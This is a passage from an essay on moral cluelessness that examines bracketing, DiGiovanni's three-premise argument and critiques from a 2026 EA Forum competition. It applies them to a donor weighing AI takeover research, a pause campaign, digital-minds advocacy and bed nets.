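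So the bottom-up verdict depends on whether the donor picks people out by who they are or by what happens to them. Picking them out by who they are seems more natural for people already alive, but she can't do this for most people who will live after a takeover, because she can't tell who they will be.

### How to divide up the effects

DiGiovanni raised a more general form of this problem before the paper appeared. A donor might give bed nets because they surely save lives now and she is clueless about all their other effects taken together. But she could just as well pick out one possible future with an astronomical number of happy lives, which the nets make less likely if they raise the risk of extinction. She could then refuse to give the nets because she is clueless about all the *other* effects taken together. Unless something makes one way of grouping the effects correct, she can get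 whichever answer she likes.

The paper prevents this kind of cherry-picking by fixing the units in advance. The units could be people or small regions of space and time. The choice matters a lot because almost any action changes who is born later.

In a constructed example, a donor can give nets that are worth 1 to a child and also affect the year 2300. Ana may be born if the donor gives the nets, and Ben may be born in the same place if the donor doesn't. Either life would be worth 100, and the probability of each is somewhere between 2% and 5%. A person who never exists counts as having a welfare of 0.

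- With people as the units, the nets are clearly better for Ana, by 2 to 5, and clearly worse for Ben, by 2 to 5. The child and Ana together favour the nets. The child and Ben together count against them. All three together give a total between −2 and 4, so neither version of bracketing has a verdict.
- With regions as the units, the place where Ana or Ben would live gets a difference between −3 and 3. That is unclear, so it drops out, and the donor gives the nets.

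Clifton therefore thinks bracketing is much more likely to guide action if the units are regions. He admits that regions, unlike people, don't seem to matter morally. He is open to using them anyway, but an altruist who cares about people needs an explanation of why her choice should depend on where they would live.

Another way out is to deny that Ben has any level of welfare in a world where he never exists. The comparison might then be unclear for both him and Ana, and bracketing would exclude them both. In discussion of the essay, Impartial Partially conceded that this is incomplete. If Ana's life would be terrible, that is surely a reason not to bring it about. When many possible people provide reasons on both sides, the author accepts that bracketing permits either option. This is consistent, but person-by-person bracketing may then often leave the donor without guidance.

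One of the judges thought that moments within people's lives were an even more plausible source of reasons than whole people. The donor may be unable to say whether avoiding a cut foot makes someone's whole life better, since the cut might teach him to wear shoes and spare him something worse. She can be much more confident that avoiding the cut spares him pain this afternoon. But in the far future, which moments exist is even more sensitive to her choice than which people exist. Some bad moments would exist only if she gave the nets and others only if she didn't, so large groups would again conflict.

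A reader of the essay described a case in which bracketing seems to exclude the wrong effect. An action gives him a snack, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and changes the chance of a long dictatorship in an unknown direction. The dictatorship might also affect the injured person, so it is unclear whether the action is better or worse for that person overall. Bracketing therefore sets that person aside and counts only the snack, which favors the action. Impartial Partially replied that other moral rules forbid leaving the glass. They probably do, but the reader's objection was that the foreseeable injury should count as a consequence. He can assess the injury itself, and it is excluded only because the dictatorship might affect the same person in ways he can't assess.

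### Going round in circles

Kollin and colleagues also show that both versions can rank options in a circle. The table gives the differences between three projects, X, Y and Z, for two people.

| Comparison | Person 1 | Person 2 | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| X minus Y | +1 | −18 to +8 | −17 to +9 |
| Y minus Z | +1 | −18 to +10 | −17 to +11 |
| Z minus X | −2 | +8 to +10 | +6 to +8 |

We set aside the effects on person 2 when comparing X and Y, so X ranks higher because it is better for person 1. Y ranks above Z in the same way. When comparing Z and X, we can assess all the effects, and Z ranks higher.

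The paper responds that bracketing determines which of two options to choose, not which is better, so the circle isn't a contradiction. For choices among all three projects, it adds a rule that permits any of them but still excludes a slightly worse copy of X.

A series of offers is more troublesome. The donor has X and can swap it for a slightly worse copy. If she declines, she can swap X for Y, and if she declines that too, for Z. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take Z over X at the last offer, and would therefore take Y at the offer before, since she would choose Y over Z. So her first decision is between Y and the worse copy of X. She takes the worse copy if it is still better than Y for person 1, and so gives up some value for nothing.

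To prevent this, the authors first exclude any plan that is clearly worse in total than another plan she could carry out. This rules out the worse copy of X, because she could have had Z. She then uses bracketing to compare the remaining options, Y and Z, and ends up with Y. This solves the problem, although it sometimes overrides bracketing's ranking of two outcomes.

They are less satisfied with how the theory handles research. A study might make an unclear effect clear, but their rule fixes at the start which effects count, so it may not recommend the study even when it seems obviously worthwhile. This is a serious gap for a donor deciding whether to act or learn more.

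### How much weight the verdict deserves

DiGiovanni, a co-author of the paper, is also unsure whether the donor should feel as strongly bound to give the nets when bracketing recommends them as she would if the other effects really cancelled out. She still cares about those effects, and they may well give her reasons for and against giving the nets that she can't weigh.

Impartial Partially objects that the same is true of ordinary uncertainty. If the nets have an even chance of doing enormous good or equal harm later, nobody thinks their immediate benefit matters less. DiGiovanni granted that this was a fair point. He also granted that, if people are the right units, a person for whom the comparison is unclear gives no reason either way. He still felt that the bracketed verdict had less force, though he found it weightier in smaller cases, such as sparing a loved one pointless pain this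 week while having no idea how it will affect the rest of their life.

His *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025) also applies the method to moral theories instead of people. Someone who gives weight to several theories may find that one of them, impartial consequentialism, has no verdict, which leaves the weighted average without one too. Bracketing lets her set that theory aside and follow the others.

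### Which AI safety goals could qualify

Bracketing tends to favour near-term welfare because people usually know more about the near effects of their actions than the distant ones. Kollin and colleagues think this holds even when the focus is on lock-in, since attempts to influence lock-in can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals, for example, might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely.

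But AI risk also concerns the near future. A commenter on Clifton's account pointed out that many people who worry about AI think it may soon kill the same children who receive bed nets. A reply in the same thread added that some concrete project must also lower the risk to people like these in expectation, and must do more for the beneficiaries who count than the alternatives would.

An example with invented numbers shows how demanding this is. Suppose the far-future effects are unclear and are set aside. Suppose also that the donor has $4.5 million, which would save 1,000 children through bed nets, and that an AI takeover would kill all eight billion people alive. Technical research would then save as many lives in expectation as the nets if it lowered the chance of a takeover by one in eight million.

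| Lives the research saves in expectation | Top-down verdict |
|---|---|
| −1,000 to 10,000 | Bed nets |
| 500 to 10,000 | None |
| 4,000 to 40,000 | Research |

In the top row, the research might raise the risk, so the comparison is unclear for everyone except the children who would get nets. In the middle row, the research is clearly good. Those children are still clearly better off with the nets, but everyone else is clearly better off with the research, and either option could be better in total. The comparison favours the research only in the bottom row, where under every distribution it saves more people now alive than the nets do.

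To reach the bottom row, the donor would have to show that the known side effects of her grant, including faster AI development, won't outweigh its benefits within the next few decades. She would also have to allow for near-term side effects nobody has thought of. The person who replied in the thread was sceptical that any project meets the first condition, because the processes involved are so unfamiliar. They were less confident that AI work would fail the second, but expected the best projects for animals to be more cost-effective.

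More modest AI safety goals have a better chance. A project might stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice, or protect hospitals from cyberattacks carried out with AI. The beneficiaries are already alive, the causal path is short, and researchers can compare injuries or breaches before and after the project. The donor would still need evidence that each dollar does more good than a dollar spent on nets.

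The pause campaign is harder to defend, even if the donor considers only people now alive. Someone who will die in three years without a new drug may lose from a pause, if AI would have helped to discover the drug in time. A healthy young person may gain from a lower risk of AI takeover. If both effects are clear and she can't weigh them against each other, the interests of these two groups support different choices.

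Uncertainty about whether today's AI systems can suffer is not a reason to set their welfare aside. A measure that would relieve their suffering if they can suffer, and otherwise do nothing, is good for them under every distribution that assigns some probability to their suffering. The donor would have to show that the measure would relieve them, and that its downsides for humans are small or can at least be weighed. Advocacy meant to protect digital minds centuries from now faces the same obstacles as any other attempt to shape the far future.

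Bracketing could favour spending the money on her family and friends over takeover research, because the benefits to them are clear. But it would hardly lead an impartial altruist to that choice, since bed nets do far more for people who benefit just as clearly. She should probably add bed nets to her list of options.

Even then, she has to consider nearby side effects. Clifton gives the example of persuading people to eat fewer animal products. This spares farmed animals, but it may leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may contain more suffering than happiness. If nobody can weigh the effects on one group against the effects on the other, bracketing doesn't settle whether to do it. The same problem could arise for the nets, because the children they save may grow up to eat meat.

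## Acting when no strategy can be shown to be better

Bracketing may give the donor an answer if she is willing to set aside most of the future when she decides. If she isn't, she may have to act without knowing which of her four options is best. DiGiovanni argues that every impartial altruist is in this position, and in June 2026 he condensed his argument into three premises.

### The three premises

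The argument applies only to preferences based on an impartial altruistic comparison of consequences, so it doesn't apply if the donor prefers research because she promised to fund it.

1. The normative premise: to justify preferring A to B on these grounds, a person must in some sense expect that an idealised version of herself, who could add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A looks good by a rule of thumb.
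2. The conceptual premise: if her understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, she has no grounds for expecting her idealised self to rate A above B, below B or equal to it. A and B are then incomparable. This rules out informal best guesses as well as exact numbers.
3. The empirical premise: unawareness makes our understanding of every pair of actions that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject at least one premise.

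The idealised self has the donor's evidence but can consider every possible world in full detail. DiGiovanni admits that it isn't clear exactly what it means to have expectations about such a self. In *AMA* he added that the first premise doesn't depend on expected value. The donor could use another method of combining all the consequences, but would have to say what it was and why it favoured A.

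Under the second premise, only some kinds of ignorance make options incomparable. A participant in *AMA* described an urn of coins, each with a grey side. For every coin that lands grey with probability *x*, the urn holds another that lands grey with probability 1 − *x*. DiGiovanni agreed that a person who draws a coin should give grey a credence of exactly 1/2, even though she doesn't know that coin's bias. The pairing makes the possible biases symmetrical, but he thinks the donor has reasons to believe that the unknown effects of her strategies aren't symmetrical.

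The third premise is the broadest because it covers every pair of actions. The pause campaign with a guide for schools beat the same campaign without one, but only because the guide's total value was fixed at 0.05 in the example. A real guide would also affect which children go on to work in AI. When a reader asked whether humans are clueless all the time, DiGiovanni answered that at present they probably are when comparing any two actions.

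### What the argument doesn't claim

DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism, like any other very far-reaching set of values, can't guide action, but that honesty and compassion still can.

He also does not conclude that AI safety work is harmful or worthless. The argument gives the donor no more reason to stop funding research than to start. Someone who leaves the field because of it would need another reason to prefer what they do next.

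In September 2026, DiGiovanni published a list of claims that critics had wrongly attributed to him, including the claim that people have no impartial reasons at all. Several critics had pointed out that a donation helps somebody, which is an impartial reason to make it. He agrees, but says they have to show that the *balance* of reasons favours the donation. He had written that we "don't have a reason" to choose one strategy over another, and now explains that he meant the balance of reasons.

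He also says the argument depends on consequences that we can picture only roughly and have conflicting information about, not on ones we have no information about. For instance, the donor knows that her research might prevent a takeover or speed up a race. A rule of ignoring consequences she knows nothing about therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

### The competition

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum ran the Cluelessness Critiques Competition. Entrants could attack a premise, show that the conclusion didn't follow, or accept the conclusion and say what an altruist should do. Aldred and Tremlett report that it drew 76 essays. DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Clifton judged them. Thornley won $2,500 for his argument about tossing a coin between two campaigns. Vinding and Impartial Partially tied for second, winning $1,500 each, Vinding for an essay on degrees of preference and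 Impartial Partially for one on bottom-up bracketing.

The organisers had also offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a solution at least as promising as bracketing. The judges withheld this prize, which remains open. They saw some promise in the winning essays, but Aldred and Tremlett write that "their minds have not been significantly changed".

Before the deadline, one reader found it strange that DiGiovanni and one of his collaborators would judge attempts to refute his argument. An organiser agreed that this wasn't ideal, but said he had tried to recruit other experts and that Mogensen had played no part in DiGiovanni's posts. But Mogensen defends a similar form of cluelessness in his paper on the two charities, so all three judges were sympathetic to it beforehand. The withheld prize is therefore only weak evidence that the entries failed to refute the argument. The judges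 could still be persuaded, though, since DiGiovanni wrote that one winning essay had moved him towards bottom-up bracketing.

### Whether some actions are plainly better

Many people object that pulling a child out of a pond surely does more good than leaving her there, so one of the premises behind the conclusion must be false, even if nobody can say which. DiGiovanni attributes objections of this kind to the philosopher Richard Chappell and to Mogensen.

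The objection is logically legitimate. Suppose someone gives each premise a credence of 0.9, assuming the earlier ones are true. Her credence in all three together is then about 0.73. But if she is also 95% sure that she is justified in thinking the rescue better on impartial grounds, her credence in the three premises together can't exceed 0.05. She has to revise at least one of these credences, and she may feel surer about the rescue than about any philosophical premise.

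DiGiovanni replies that nobody can tell by intuition alone which action has the better total consequences. A judgment about the total is only as good as the beliefs about the individual consequences, and those consequences are too complex for intuition to survey. He doesn't reject intuitions in general.

His reply seems right about the total, but it leaves much of the intuition intact. It is obvious that the child will live if she is rescued, and that someone who walks past her does wrong. A rescuer who learns that the child's descendants will change the population for a thousand years, in ways nobody can predict, won't become less sure that she should pull the child out. So her confidence probably never depended on the total. The objection also doesn't help the donor much, because few people find it obvious that technical research is better than a pause campaign, or the reverse.

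Other critics think the first premise sets too high a standard. One entrant described a poor chess player who makes a move to defend his king with no idea what a grandmaster would do, and argued that the player surely has a good reason for the move. DiGiovanni answers in the September list that a person only needs to *expect* her idealised self to agree, not to know it. The chess player can meet this standard because defending the king is common advice from people who have won many games, but nobody can give the donor comparable advice about the far future.

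Another entrant pointed out that an idealised self might calculate how a coin will land and bet accordingly, while we do better to keep our money. But the premise allows for this. Suppose a bet wins 10 on heads and loses 12 on tails. The idealised self would value it at 10 or −12, depending on how the coin will land. The donor has equal reason to expect each value, so the bet's expected value for her is −1 and she should decline.

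### Other meanings of "impartial"

One entrant accepted that altruistic comparisons should be impartial but denied that impartiality requires including all possible consequences. The American Bar Association requires judges to be competent, diligent and free from bias, none of which requires them to consider the distant future. The philosopher Richard Bradley uses a condition under which it doesn't matter which people have which levels of welfare. A comparison could satisfy either requirement while covering only some of the consequences.

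The point about the word is fair, but neither definition helps the donor much. A diligent judge doesn't disregard half the evidence just because it is hard to weigh. And if it doesn't matter who receives a benefit, it presumably doesn't matter whether that person lives now or in a thousand years. To narrow the comparison, she needs a separate reason to leave out future people.

The entrant replies that a limit can be reasonable without a deep principle behind it. Laws that a constitution makes predictable are less arbitrary than an absolute ruler's whims, even if both came from a king. The donor could likewise fix a time limit in advance and apply it to every choice. But suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pause campaign does 2 units of good in its first fifty years and 3 units of harm in the next fifty. The campaign would look good under a fifty-year limit but bad under a hundred-year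 one. Both limits would be predictable, and she would still have no reason to choose one over the other.

The objection is more successful at limiting the argument's scope. DiGiovanni's conclusion matters to people who want to give weight to everyone their choice affects. Someone who realises from the definition that she only ever cared about the next few generations has a different aim, and may be able to pursue it.

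### Moffett's argument from agency

Marc Moffett, a philosopher whose essay was shortlisted, thinks a preference is altruistic because of the agent's aim. Suppose the donor knows that two grants would do equal good and tosses a coin to choose between them. Her choice is arbitrary, but she is still trying to do good, and it would be odd to call it unjustified. So arbitrariness alone can't make a preference unjustified.

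Moffett compares the donor with the tied grants to two other donors. The first tosses a coin without checking whether either charity is solvent. Her choice isn't justified, because she ignored guidance she could easily have had. The second checks everything she can, finds no difference and remains unaware of most long-run effects. Moffett thinks she is as justified as the donor with the tied grants, because both have used all the guidance they could. He proposes replacing the first premise with a rule that a person must use the guidance within her reach and decide whatever it leaves open in a way that serves her altruistic aim.

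DiGiovanni could say that better guidance exists and people haven't found it yet. Moffett argues that unawareness would then be temporary, and DiGiovanni's argument would lose its generality. This loss seems small, because DiGiovanni already accepts that cluelessness might be temporary, and the donor still has to decide this year.

Moffett gives her a good reason not to feel that she has betrayed her altruism by choosing. But DiGiovanni makes a different claim, that she has no justified *preference*, and tossing a coin doesn't give her one. Even with the tied grants, she would have no objection if the coin landed the other way.

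The more controversial part of Moffett's rule is the importance it gives to near-term effects. He says it forbids tossing a coin between feeding people and burning money, because we can compare the near-term effects and that comparison is decisive. That verdict is surely right, but it follows from the rule only if a clear near-term difference may settle a choice whose long-run effects are unclear, which is what bracketing is meant to establish. According to Aldred and Tremlett, the judges found the essay particularly well argued but less relevant to action than the winners.

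Moffett also disputes the third premise for certain kinds of action. His example is education, which makes further learning easier and helps people notice and correct mistakes. Even selfish people try to avoid the worst outcomes, so he expects good effects to last longer than bad ones. A commenter objected that education might help people who speed up AI at least as much as people who make it safe. Moffett answered that teaching some subjects, such as intellectual humility, is more likely to have good effects than teaching others. His argument about self-correction is weakest for a takeover, the donor's main concern, because humans might no longer be able to correct anything afterward.

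### Other moral reasons

If the first premise holds, the donor can still decide on moral grounds other than total consequences. She could refuse to fund a campaign that exaggerates the danger, keep a promise to a research group, or look after a sick friend.

But she can't just add these reasons to her estimate of the consequences, because a little extra weight for honesty wouldn't settle a choice between incomparable options, any more than the guide for schools would.

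The donor can decide on the basis of honesty if she treats it as a rule instead of a quantity. Most people allow exceptions to the rule, for example when a lie would prevent a disaster, but a sensible exception requires good grounds for expecting the lie to prevent one. If the donor is clueless about the total effects of lying, she can't use those effects to justify an exception, so the rule still applies. Cluelessness therefore gives people fewer grounds for making exceptions to ordinary moral rules.

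Such rules are more useful for ruling out ways of acting than for choosing a cause. For example, someone can honestly run either a pause campaign or a research group. Care and special obligations give more specific guidance, but they often favour helping family and friends, which is awkward for a donor who set out to help strangers.

Supporters of a duty to help strangers still have to compare some consequences because, as one of the judges observed before the competition, any plausible morality must favour saving two drowning children over one if all else is equal. They then have to explain why the comparison doesn't bring cluelessness back. They could say that the duty covers only the people their money reaches directly. That would make the duty usable, but they would again be relying on something like bracketing.

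### Lexical filtering

Kuutti Lappalainen proposes "lexical filtering", in which the donor applies her values in strict order. She starts with impartial welfare, rejecting any option that does worse than another under every distribution. If several options remain, she compares them by her second value, then by her third.

Using a second value only when the first doesn't settle the choice is attractive because the donor never gives up a clear gain in the first for the sake of the second. Someone who wouldn't sacrifice any welfare for beauty may still prefer the more beautiful of two worlds if they are equal in welfare. Lappalainen extends this from ties to cases where the options can't be ranked by welfare.

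The extension causes problems because incomparable options don't behave like tied ones. The table applies figures from one of Lappalainen's examples to the donor's options.

| Option | Welfare, first distribution | Welfare, second distribution | Duties to people close to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pause campaign | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Technical research | 1 | 1 | 0 |

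If her only options are the pause campaign and her family and friends, she can't compare them in welfare, so she follows her duties and chooses her family and friends. Between the campaign and research, she again follows her duties and chooses the campaign. But research does better in welfare than family and friends under both distributions, so between those two she chooses research, which makes her choices cyclic.

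If all three options are available, research eliminates family and friends, and her duties then favour the campaign. If the research group closes, nothing eliminates family and friends, and she switches to them. As with the rule of smallest maximum regret, her choice depends on whether an option she doesn't choose is available.

The method can also make her avoid information. In another of Lappalainen's examples, A is better than B in the first value by 4 under both distributions, so she chooses A. She could first find out whether a certain claim is true, which has probability one half under both distributions. If it is true, A is better by 10 under the first distribution and worse by 2 under the second. If it is false, these figures swap. Either way, the first value would no longer settle the choice, and she would choose B because it is better in the second value. As long as she wants to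 end up with A, she would accept a loss of up to 4 in the first value to avoid finding out.

Lappalainen suggests choosing between complete plans and excluding any that a more important value clearly condemns, much as Kollin and colleagues do for bracketing. This prevents certain losses, but it requires the donor to foresee her future choices, and Lappalainen grants that an unaware person may not foresee them.

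Lexical filtering has a further problem if DiGiovanni's third premise is true. Impartial welfare would then never provide a reason to choose one option over another, so every decision would depend on the second value. A donor who considers welfare infinitely more important than her duties to her friends would give her friends everything. Lexical filtering would still be consistent, but her most important value would have no effect on what she did.

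### Looking for an option that is good enough

Policy analysts sometimes face long-term decisions for which nobody can agree on probabilities. One approach, known as robust satisficing, is to list many scenarios and choose a policy whose results are acceptable in as many of them as possible. Mogensen and Thorstad have examined this rule. It avoids relying entirely on one model of the future and doesn't require a best option.

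The rule suits a company planning how to respond to accidents over the next two years. Managers can say which losses would be unacceptable, and they can test the plan against a leak, a power cut and a malicious employee.

If the donor chooses the option that is acceptable in the most scenarios, her choice depends on how she divides them. Suppose she lists five, and research has acceptable results in the first three while a pause campaign has acceptable results in the last two. She would choose research, by three to two. If she then splits the fourth scenario into three versions, she would choose the campaign, by four to three, although only her list has changed. She could correct this by weighting the scenarios, but the weights would amount to the probabilities that she couldn't find.

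She also has to judge which futures are acceptable. To judge whether "cooperative AI systems take over" is acceptable, she needs at least a rough estimate of how good that future would be, and her unawareness prevents her from making one on impartial grounds.

### Spreading the money

Another entrant recommended dividing resources among several strategies. Suppose research is worth 3 under one distribution and −2 under another, while a pause campaign is worth −2 under the first and 3 under the second. Neither beats doing nothing, because each is worse than doing nothing under one of the distributions. If half the money does half as much good or harm, dividing it equally between them is worth 0.5 under both distributions and so beats doing nothing.

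Dividing the money works here because each strategy succeeds where the other fails, and the donor would need some reason to believe that this is true of her real options. If both strategies alarm governments into building AI faster, there may be a third distribution on which each is worth −1. Dividing the money would then also be worth −1 on that distribution, so the donor again couldn't show that acting is better than doing nothing. Diversification protects against a mistake about one strategy, but not against an overlooked effect that all of them share.

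Even without the third distribution, the mixture isn't better than research alone. It does worse by 2.5 under the first distribution and better by 2.5 under the second. Some mixtures accomplish nothing, such as giving equal funding to campaigns for and against a pause.

People also diversify because the first dollars given to a project usually achieve more than later ones. That is a good reason when the project is known to help, but if it might do harm, the first dollars might also do most of the harm.

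### Betting on a view that gives guidance

Toby Crisford's essay starts from a natural reaction to the whole argument: if it is right, nothing the donor does is better than anything else, so she may as well assume that it is wrong. A bet of this kind is sound when the rival view assigns the options equal value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a credence of 0.1 to a view on which research is better than spending the money on her friends by 10, and 0.9 to a view on which the two are exactly equal. The expected advantage of research is

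0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

She gains if the first view is true and loses nothing if it is false.

But DiGiovanni's view is that the difference is indeterminate, which is not the same as zero. Suppose the second view allows any difference from −100 to 100. The expected advantage of research now runs from

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−100) = −89 to 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 100 = 91.

The bet no longer has a clearly best option. Research would be the best option throughout the range only if its advantage on the first view exceeded 900.

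The donor might answer that this calculation misrepresents her doubt, which is about whether best guesses are a legitimate basis for a decision, not about which of two worlds she lives in. If they are legitimate, she should fund research, and if they aren't, impartial altruism gives her no reason not to. This is a better argument, and it resembles DiGiovanni's suggestion that a person could set aside a moral theory that gives no guidance and follow the others. But then she has to take into account every view that does give guidance, including common-sense morality and bracketing, which don't particularly favour research on takeovers.

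DiGiovanni adds that one can't act on "assume the argument is wrong" without specifying where it is wrong. Crisford answers by assuming that the difference in value between two actions is usually small. He thinks a person may use one set of probabilities to make decisions and another to describe her beliefs.

He defends the choice with a problem about two curves. We have plenty of noisy measurements of both curves up to *x* = 10, fewer beyond that and eventually none. We must say which curve encloses the larger area. Some starting assumptions make the answer depend on random noise, so repeating the measurements would keep changing it. Crisford would reject those assumptions before looking at any data, because they make the problem impossible to solve. The remaining assumptions treat the measured part of the curves as a guide to the rest.

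More than one assumption makes the problem solvable. We could assume that whichever curve is higher before 10 stays higher afterwards, or that it falls so far that the other encloses the larger area. Each assumption gives a stable answer, but the two answers are opposite. The first assumption is more natural for most curves, but whether it is natural for a civilisation after a takeover is the point in dispute. Crisford accepts some arbitrariness here. He thinks consequentialism is valuable because it isolates the arbitrary part, so that two people can trace their disagreement to different starting assumptions. That helps them understand each other, but it doesn't settle which assumption the donor should adopt.

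### What follows for the donor's choice

DiGiovanni points out that people who reject the argument for different reasons should act differently. The table applies this to the donor's three AI strategies and to near-term work such as providing bed nets or protecting hospitals from cyberattacks.

| Position | Takeover research | Pause campaign | Digital-minds advocacy | Near-term work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
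| Reject the normative premise and bracket | Only if it clearly does more for those alive now than bed nets | The same test, but people alive now have conflicting interests | Only measures that would help existing systems | Favoured |
| Reject the conceptual premise and use a best guess | Favoured if the estimate is highest after every side effect | Favoured if the extra time outweighs the risk from rivals | Favoured if it protects many future minds without weakening control | Judged by its long-run effects too |
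| Reject the empirical premise | Needs evidence that side effects are limited and human control is much better | Needs evidence about how rivals would respond | Needs evidence about its effect on control of AI | Loses to any strategy shown to be better in total |
| Accept all three and use other moral reasons | Permitted, and favoured if she has promised it | Permitted if honest | Supported by compassion if existing systems may suffer | Supported by care and duties to help |
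| Accept all three and diversify | A share if it fails in different conditions from the others | A share on the same terms | A share on the same terms | A share on the same terms |
| Assume with Crisford that effects are small | Little weight for speculative benefits | Little weight for speculative benefits | Little weight for speculative benefits | Favoured where evidence is good |

A donor who is sure that the argument fails somewhere can't just continue as before. If she relies on best guesses, they have to include the speculative effects, and if she brackets, she should probably move her money to near-term work.

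Lexical filtering isn't in the table because what it recommends depends entirely on the donor's second value. Compassion for beings who may be suffering now could favour a measure to protect existing AI systems, while loyalty favours her friends.

The funder might still fund AI takeover research because she has the right contacts and nobody has offered her anything better. DiGiovanni thinks she should give those reasons instead of claiming to have weighed all the consequences. Her grant would be the same size, but she would probably be more willing to move it if a better option appeared.
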